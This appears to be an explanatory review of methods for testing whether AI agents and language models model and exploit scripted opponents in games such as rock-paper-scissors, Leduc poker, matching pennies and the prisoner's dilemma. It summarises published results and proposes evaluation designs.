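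Changing the payoffs while keeping the bot's script can separate an agent that models the opponent from one that only learns which moves earn rewards. Suppose an agent has played rock against the scissors-heavy bot for 200 rounds, and the evaluator then announces that every losing move now wins and every winning move loses. Paper now beats scissors and earns 0.4 a round, while rock loses 0.4. An agent with a model of the bot can switch to paper at once. A reward learner still favours rock because of its past wins. It needs about 200 more rounds to bring rock's average down to zero, and even then it may avoid paper because of paper's old losses.

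The new payoffs have to change the best response. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave rock as the best reply, so both agents would play as before. The evaluator also has to check that the new payoffs don't change how the bot plays. Two of the bots in Cross and colleagues' experiments choose each move based on whether they won, lost or tied the previous round, so reversing the rules would change their play unless their scripts kept the old definition of a win.

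Passing this test is more informative than failing it. A network trained under one set of payoffs may have no input for a new set, and would then fail however good its model of the opponent was. An agent that stores the whole match could pass by rescoring every past round under the new payoffs. It would then be using the record as a model of the opponent, so it would be reasonable to say that it has one.

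Riemer and colleagues told a language model, Llama 3 70B, which move its single-action opponent was about to make and asked it to maximise its reward. With the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds in the prompt, the model fell short of the ceiling by 0.153 points a round. Without the payoffs the shortfall was 0.103, and without the record it was 1.275, which is worse than playing at random. A player who worked out its reply from the opponent's predicted move would need the payoffs and could ignore the record. The model relied on the record instead, which looks more like repeating moves that had scored well before.

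### Programs fitted to an agent's play

Researchers who can't look inside an agent can fit a simpler program to its moves and examine that. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for people and four language models in 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve their scores. They scored each program on how accurately it predicted the player's next move from the match so far, and on how simple it was. For each player, they chose the simplest program that predicted new matches almost as well as the best one.

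All of the chosen programs combine reward learning with a running record of the opponent's moves. They differ in how detailed that record is.

| Player | What the fitted program records about the opponent |
|---|---|
| Humans and GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each previous move |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of previous moves |

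Wang and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people because the AIs keep more complex models of the opponent. They treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data and don't claim that these are true accounts of how the players decide.

That caution is justified, because the two components overlap. The Gemini 2.5 Pro program's reward table stores the value of each move after each pair of previous moves by the two players. After a round, the program also updates the values of the moves it didn't play, using what they would have earned. If it updated all three moves at the same rate, the table would implicitly contain a model of the opponent, because anyone who knew the payoffs could calculate from its values how often the opponent makes each move.

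The code also shows that the human program never calculates a best response to a forecast of the opponent's next move, although Wang and colleagues' summary lists every program as doing so. It uses the opponent's move frequencies only to decide which entries in its own reward table to look up, so it is closer to a reward learner that takes context into account. The Gemini 2.5 Pro program does calculate a reply from its forecast and the payoffs.

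Other results suggest that the exact size of the opponent model is uncertain. After refitting, the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's play almost equally well. Their accuracy, measured as the typical probability a program gave to the player's actual move (0.333 for random guessing), differed by only 0.017 on the GPT 5.1 matches and by 0.005 or less on the Gemini matches. Nearly all the programs with the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity used reward learning, while a smaller majority modelled the opponent.

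Reversing the rules would be a useful next experiment because the fitted programs predict different results. Part of the Gemini program's choice would change immediately, while the human program would have to relearn its values. Wang and colleagues tested one change of payoffs, multiplying them all by ten. The Gemini 2.5 Flash program's accuracy fell from 0.491 to 0.462, which suggests that the fit is fairly robust, but this test can't distinguish a model of the opponent from learned rewards.

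### Good predictions and poor play

It seems simpler to ask the agent what its opponent will do next. Riemer and colleagues did this in the matches against single-action bots, where the ceiling is 1 point a round. They compared how often the agent's predictions were right, how far short of the ceiling it would have fallen by acting on them, and how far short it actually fell.

| Agent | Correct predictions | Shortfall if it acted on its predictions | Actual shortfall |
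|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Mixtral, an older open language model, predicted almost every move but captured less than half of the available gain. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, captured 93%, although acting on its stated predictions would have captured only 46%. So a correct prediction doesn't show that the agent uses it when it plays, and an agent that predicts wrongly may still have some basis for choosing its moves.

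Prediction accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral for a step-by-step explanation before its prediction, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing. A more direct test would compare each move with the prediction the agent gave in the same round. An agent that models its opponent should usually play the best reply to its own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

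Training an agent to predict its opponent doesn't guarantee a gain either. Caen and colleagues built a Leduc agent whose single network outputs both its own action and a prediction of the opponent's. Its gains over equilibrium play ranged from 0.821 big blinds a hand against a hyper-aggressive opponent to −0.171 against the mild over-caller. Caen and colleagues think it bluffs too much against players who rarely fold. They conclude that accurate modelling isn't enough, because the agent must also learn to turn its model into a good reply.

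The design makes this failure possible, since the prediction is not an input to the agent's choice of action. But we can't tell from the published results whether the agent predicted the caller well and replied badly, or predicted it badly, because Caen and colleagues report only one prediction error for all opponents combined. That error fell from 1.10, the error from guessing evenly among three actions, to 0.59, which corresponds to giving the opponent's actual action a probability of about 55%. How good that is depends on how much the opponents randomise. An evaluator could judge it by comparing it with the error of a predictor that knows each opponent's script but sees only what the agent sees.

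The gain of 0.821 doesn't prove that the agent models its opponents either. Its training pushed it hardest towards best responses against the most exploitable opponents, so it may have learned a general style that punishes aggression. Caen and colleagues didn't test the agent with its history hidden, which would have helped distinguish that style from adaptation.

In other experiments, predictions and results improve together. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an agent around GPT-4o that draws a graph of how an opponent seems to reach its decisions, uses the graph to predict the opponent's next decision, and then chooses its own. They tested it in a game where players pick numbers and try to be closest to 80% of the group's average. The next table shows what happened as they added each part.

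| Version of the agent | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed graph | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps in the opponent's reasoning | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With less useful steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of past correct predictions | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Better prediction can't easily explain the whole improvement. The fixed graph cut the error by 12.6 percentage points and raised the win rate by 0.15. The intermediate steps cut the error by 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 0.32, so they may have helped the agent choose its own number as well as predict other people's. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs describe patterns inferred from observation, which they haven't verified as the causes of the opponent's decisions.

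### Replacing the agent's model

The most direct test is to change the agent's model of the opponent and see whether its play changes. Cao and colleagues came close to this when they gave the finished graph and examples to a weaker language model, Llama 3 8B, without further training. The model's prediction error fell from 76.1% to 45.8%, and its win rate rose from 0.07 to 0.31.

Cross and colleagues separated finding a pattern from acting on it. Their agent, also built on GPT-4o, writes down guesses about its opponent's rule, scores each guess by how well it predicts new moves, and acts on the best one. It won 74% to 77% of rounds against most of the simple bots. Without the component that makes and tests guesses, it won between 14% and 50%. It also did little better than chance against the two bots that react to wins, losses and ties.

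When given a written description of the opponent's true rule, the agent won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots, including the two that react to results. It did nearly as well when it had to choose the rule from a list of all seven. Its main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right rule, since it could recognise and use the rule once it was listed. Even with the description, the agent still struggled against the seventh bot, whose rule combines the last result with the bot's previous step and takes 352 words and nine separate conditions to describe. A low score against this bot is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent has the right model.

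The opposite test is to give the agent a false rule and check that it loses in the way the rule implies. Something similar happened by accident with a bot that usually copies the agent's previous move. The agent often guessed that the bot would instead play the move that beats the agent's previous one. With this belief, an agent that has just played rock expects paper and plays scissors, then loses when the bot copies the rock. The agent won less often than it would have by playing at random.

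A low win rate alone wouldn't show that the agent was using a model, because an agent that keeps repeating its own moves will also lose heavily to a bot that beats its previous move. But here the agent had written down its mistaken belief, and its losses were the ones that belief would cause.

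## What language models capture from scripted opponents

Wang and colleagues fitted their programs to matches that also show how well language models exploit simple bots. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the smaller open model GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 bots, with 300 rounds per game. Wang and colleagues compared the models with 411 people whom Brockbank and Vul (2024) had tested on the same bots, with 23 to 45 games per bot.

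### What the 15 bots offer

A win scores 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who moves at random therefore averages (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point a round against any opponent. No strategy guarantees more, so 2/3 is the baseline.

Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats their own last move, and obey it in 90% of rounds. If the other two moves share the remaining 10% equally, the best reply earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.65 points a round, which leaves an available gain of 1.98. Wang and colleagues report win rates instead of points. If ties and losses are equally common in the rounds an agent doesn't win, a win rate converts as follows:

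captured share = (win rate − 1/3) / (0.9 − 1/3)

An agent that wins 60% of rounds captures about 0.47 of the available gain, and one that wins 80% captures about 0.82. The exact share depends on how many of the other rounds are ties and how many are losses. At a 60% win rate, it would be 0.57 if they were all ties and 0.37 if they were all losses.

The other eight bots adapt. Each keeps a record of what the agent tends to do and plays the move that beats the agent's most likely choice. The ceiling against these eight is below 3 points a round, because the agent's own moves change the record. Wang and colleagues' description of all 15 bots as fully exploitable by a player who tracks their patterns suggests the full 3 points.

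The simplest adaptive bot counts how often the agent repeats a move, steps up to the move that beats it, or steps down to the move it beats. While one count is highest, the agent can predict the bot's move and win 3 points. But it wins by making one of the less common choices, so the counts even out. When two counts tie for highest, the bot predicts one of them at random. The agent can earn an average of 1.5 points by making the third choice, or 1 point by making the better of the two leading choices.

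The highest of three counts is always at least a third of the total. In at least a third of rounds, then, the agent has to make a choice that already leads or shares the lead. Those rounds earn at most 1 point on average and the others at most 3, so the ceiling is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 7/3, or about 2.33 points a round.

An agent can reach this ceiling by repeating a cycle of two certain wins and one gamble worth 1 point. An agent that always takes the best immediate reply goes for the 1.5 points instead, which leaves all three counts level and the bot's next move unpredictable. This agent averages 1.72 points, a captured share of 0.63. An agent can therefore predict this bot as well as possible and still miss over a third of the available gain because it doesn't plan ahead. The same limit applies to the more complex adaptive bots, which keep separate counts for different situations.

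### Where the models beat people and where nobody won

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did overall. The hardest bots show the differences most clearly.

| Opponent | People and GPT OSS 120B | The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed-rule bots that react to the last result | Near chance | Noticeably better |
| The most complex fixed-rule bot | Near chance | Near chance |
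| The two hardest adaptive bots | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

A win rate near chance means a captured share of about zero. Every player therefore missed nearly 600 available points a game against the most complex fixed-rule bot.

Each game contained enough evidence to find this bot's pattern. The bot chooses its move based on its last result and its last step, which gives nine possible situations. Each would come up about 33 times in a game if they were equally common, and since the bot follows its rule 90% of the time, a learner that knew what to count would need only a few examples of each. Cross and colleagues' agent also did poorly against a bot of this kind, even with the rule written out for it, so finding the pattern may not be the only difficulty.

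Much of the stronger models' advantage over people came from reaching a near-optimal win rate earlier in the game. People eventually reached a similar rate, so the gap in average win rate over 300 rounds is larger than the gap at the end.

Each prompt to the models contained the complete record of earlier rounds and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw both moves and the result after each round, but had to remember anything older. The models may have learned faster partly because they had this written record. An evaluator could check by showing people the same record or by limiting the models' record to the last few rounds.

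GPT OSS 120B had the same record but played worse as the record grew. Its win rate fell during games against the fixed-rule bots, which can't have learned to beat it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model handles long inputs badly. If so, a shorter record should stop the decline.

Earlier models did much worse. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with those of Fan and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and that GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modelling but remained worse than people. Those games lasted only ten rounds, though, which left little time to exploit an opponent. The improvement is probably real, but its size can't be measured from these two studies.

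### One habit against two bots

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, June 2025) shows how a model can score well without adapting. In its test, six models played rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots, with three 50-round matches per pairing. A win with rock gives the winner 4 points and the loser 0, any other win gives 3 and 1, and a tie gives each player 2. The two players' points always add up to 4 per round, so the agent's lead over the bot is a zero-sum score with a baseline of 0.

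- The step-up bot usually repeats its move after a win. After a loss, it usually switches to the move that beats its last one.
- The step-down bot usually switches after a win to the move that its last one beats. After a loss, it usually repeats its move.

"Usually" means 80% of the time, and both bots move at random after a tie. Working backwards from the end of the match, as for CopyBot, gives the largest average lead a player could build in 50 rounds. That lead is about 82 points against the step-up bot and 94 against the step-down bot, if their first moves are random.

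The best response to the step-down bot is sometimes to lose a round on purpose. When the bot is likely to play rock, the agent plays scissors, because the bot will probably play scissors after winning with rock. The agent can then play rock and win the largest payoff in the game.

| Player | Lead over the step-up bot | Captured share | Lead over the step-down bot | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
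| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 0.44 | −23.3 | −0.25 |
| O1 | 24.0 | 0.29 | −8.0 | −0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 | 18.0 | 0.22 | 13.3 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 0.19 | −52.7 | −0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.03 | −7.3 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.7 | −0.11 | −15.3 | −0.16 |
| People | 6.3 | 0.08 | 24.7 | 0.26 |

With three matches per pairing, each model's lead has a standard error of roughly 9 points, or 0.1 in the share of available exploitation captured. Most small differences between models are therefore within the noise, but DeepSeek-R1's loss to the step-down bot is larger than the noise.

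Zheng and colleagues found that the models tended to step down after a loss, for example from rock to scissors. GPT-4o and O1 did so more than 70% of the time when they played other models. This habit works against the step-up bot but not the step-down bot. Suppose a model loses with rock to paper, then steps down to scissors. The step-up bot probably repeats paper, so the model wins. The step-down bot probably moves to rock, so the model loses again. The model then steps down to paper while the bot moves to scissors, and the model loses a third time.

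The models hardly changed this habit between the two bots. People did adapt, repeating their winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against the step-down bot, which usually repeats a losing move. An evaluator who used only the step-up bot would have concluded that most of these models exploit opponents better than people do. GPT-4o's share of 0.44 probably comes more from its habit than from working out how the bot plays.

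### How predictable the models are

The newest of these results concern exposure. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) tested six models in a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Row wants the two choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. The table lists Row's payoff first, then Column's, as multiples of a base amount.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
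|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 2, 4 or 8; 1 | 1; 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1; 2 | 2; 1 |

Only Row's payoff for matching on Top changes. In equilibrium, Row still plays Top half the time, because Row's mix has to make Column indifferent and Column's payoffs haven't changed. Column plays Left with probability 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on that payoff.

Each decision was a one-off game, so the models had no opponent to learn about. All six favored the large payoff. When that payoff was 8, they played Top as Row in at least 95% of replies, and an opponent who expected this could play Right and win nearly every time.

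To measure what such an opponent could gain, Foster split each prompt's replies in half, used one half to choose the opponent's best action, and calculated that action's payoff against the other half. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all payoff levels. In the second condition, the model could request random numbers between 0 and 1 before choosing.

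| Model | Opponent's gain, no random numbers | Opponent's gain, random numbers available | Upper bound for a fully informed opponent, random numbers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 18.8% |

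A 25% gain for the opponent is about as bad as this game allows for most players. Always playing Top as Row and Right as Column would give the opponent an average gain of 25.7%. The percentages are small because every outcome has a positive payoff, so the opponent's equilibrium payoff is already large.

Nemotron exceeded that figure because, as Column, it nearly always chose the action the prompt listed first. In half of the prompts this was Left, which lets Row collect 8 times the base amount instead of the equilibrium average of 1.875 times. Nemotron lost only half of the base amount each time. The game is zero-sum only when all matches pay the same. Otherwise, the opponent's gain can be much larger than the model's loss, so it isn't exposure in the strict sense.

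With random numbers available, the opponent's gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models may still be exploitable, because Foster had only ten replies per prompt from each, and the opponent chose its action based on five of them. An opponent who knew Haiku's true probabilities might gain up to 14.3%.

The other four models remained exploitable, partly because they didn't always use the random-number tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the large payoff was 2, but in only 7% when that payoff was 4 or 8.

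A player can choose each action equally often and still be completely predictable. When the large payoff was 2, Gemma 4 as Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies without the tool. Foster had varied the order of the actions, so Gemma 4 chose Top in exactly half of the replies and Bottom in the other half.

Showing the models their own past choices didn't solve the problem either. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster asked them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models kept their totals close to even by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time. An opponent could have predicted most of those choices by always guessing that the model would switch.

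Prompting can also make a language model less exploitable without an outside source of random numbers, as in the rock-paper-scissors matches of *String Seed of Thought*. The bots in that test saw the full history of both players' moves, but the language model saw none, so its average score near zero doesn't measure how well it would exploit them.

### Failing to notice a weakness

A low captured share can mean that the agent didn't notice the opponent's weakness, that it noticed but failed to act on it, or that it chose not to take the gain. These causes need different remedies, and the last may not need one.

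The clearest evidence that agents fail to notice an opponent's pattern comes from agents that write down their beliefs. In Cross and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiments, all the bots followed rules, but the agent recorded several guesses that its opponent played each move at random with equal probability. An agent that believes this has no reason to prefer any move.

A player can find a profitable response without describing the opponent. One human participant, for example, reported that playing rock, paper and scissors in order would either win or tie. Asking an agent to describe its opponent may therefore miss some of what it has learned.

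### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Foster read 68 of the models' explanations from games where the large payoff was 4 or 8. In all 16 of Gemma 4's and all 12 of Qwen3.8's, the model computed the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, but chose Top because it had to pick something. Foster says Haiku also computed the equilibrium mix in all 20 sampled replies, although the paper's appendix marks two of them as wrong and one as incomplete.

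In the task with stated probabilities, the models' choice frequencies missed those probabilities by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points when they had no random numbers. With random numbers, the error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, close to what chance alone would produce. So all six models can carry out a mixed strategy when given the probabilities and a source of randomness, but some of them didn't choose a mixed strategy in the game.

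Playing as Row, Gemini named Goeree and Holt (2001), the paper the game comes from, in the explanations for two of ten sampled replies. A model that recognises an experiment may repeat reported results from its training data, so evaluators would do better to write new games and new rules for the opponents than to use well-known ones.

### Choosing not to take the gain

In a zero-sum game against a bot, an agent has little reason to avoid exploiting it. Wang and colleagues also asked their models for the best move, so unwillingness probably does not explain the near-chance results. Foster's prompts, by contrast, called the opponent "another participant" and listed the payoffs without telling the model to maximise its own.

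Some models considered the other player's earnings. Haiku chose Left as Column in 17% to 19% of replies when the large payoff was 4 or 8. All ten of its sampled Left replies gave joint earnings as the reason, as did all five of Gemma 4's. If Row plays Top and the large payoff is 8, Left earns Column one unit less than Right but earns Row seven more. The fitted opponent may therefore have gained partly from these models' generosity, which the measure can't distinguish from predictability.

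The conflict is sharper in the prisoner's dilemma. In Zheng and colleagues' version, two cooperators earn 65 each and two defectors earn 35 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 100 and the cooperator earns 10. Against a bot that always cooperates, defecting therefore raises the agent's payoff by 35 and lowers the bot's by 55. The baseline is 35, which a player can guarantee by defecting, so an agent that always cooperates with this bot has a captured share of (65 − 35)/(100 − 35) = 0.46. Many users would prefer that agent to one that always defects and has a share of 1.

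Restraint is harder to justify when the other player doesn't cooperate. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven tournaments in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating when opponents punished them, while Google's Gemini models took advantage of openings. OpenAI's models also rarely changed their behaviour after considering how long the game would last. They may strongly prefer cooperation or may be failing to adapt, and we can't tell which from the cooperation rate alone. The Decoder notes that the models were small and sometimes old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

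The wording of a prompt can affect a model's choices more than any stable preference does. Zheng and colleagues described a one-round prisoner's dilemma in two ways. When they told Claude 3.5 that the game would last one round, it cooperated 37.5% of the time. When they told it that the game would continue after each round with probability zero, which means the same thing, it cooperated every time. People cooperated about 10% of the time in both cases. An evaluator who used only the second wording might have concluded that Claude 3.5 firmly refuses to exploit anyone.

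### Separating the explanations with instructions

An evaluator can test these explanations by changing what the agent knows and what it has permission to do. The first change is to give the agent the opponent's rule. The second is to tell the agent that the opponent is a program with nothing at stake, and that the agent's task is to earn as many points as possible. The next table gives invented captured shares for one agent with neither change, either one alone, or both.

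| | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise points against a program |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's rule not given | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Opponent's rule given | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Neither change helps this agent much by itself, because the agent needs both to know the rule and to regard using it as acceptable. An evaluator who tried only one change would wrongly rule out the explanation it was meant to test. With both changes, the agent has the information and the permission, so the remaining 0.10 is a failure to act.

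Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Cross and colleagues' agent mainly failed to notice the bots' rules, since it beat most of the bots easily once it had those rules. Riemer and colleagues' test suggests that Llama 3 70B failed to act on what it knew, since it fell short of the ceiling even when it knew the opponent's next move. Both studies used rock-paper-scissors, where restraint is unlikely to matter much.

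Telling an agent to maximise points can reduce its restraint, but it may also make the agent reason more carefully. To control for this, the evaluator can give the same instruction in a zero-sum game against an opponent of similar difficulty. If the instruction raises the agent's share by 0.05 in that game and by 0.40 in a game where exploitation hurts a cooperative partner, most of the 0.40 increase probably comes from reduced restraint.
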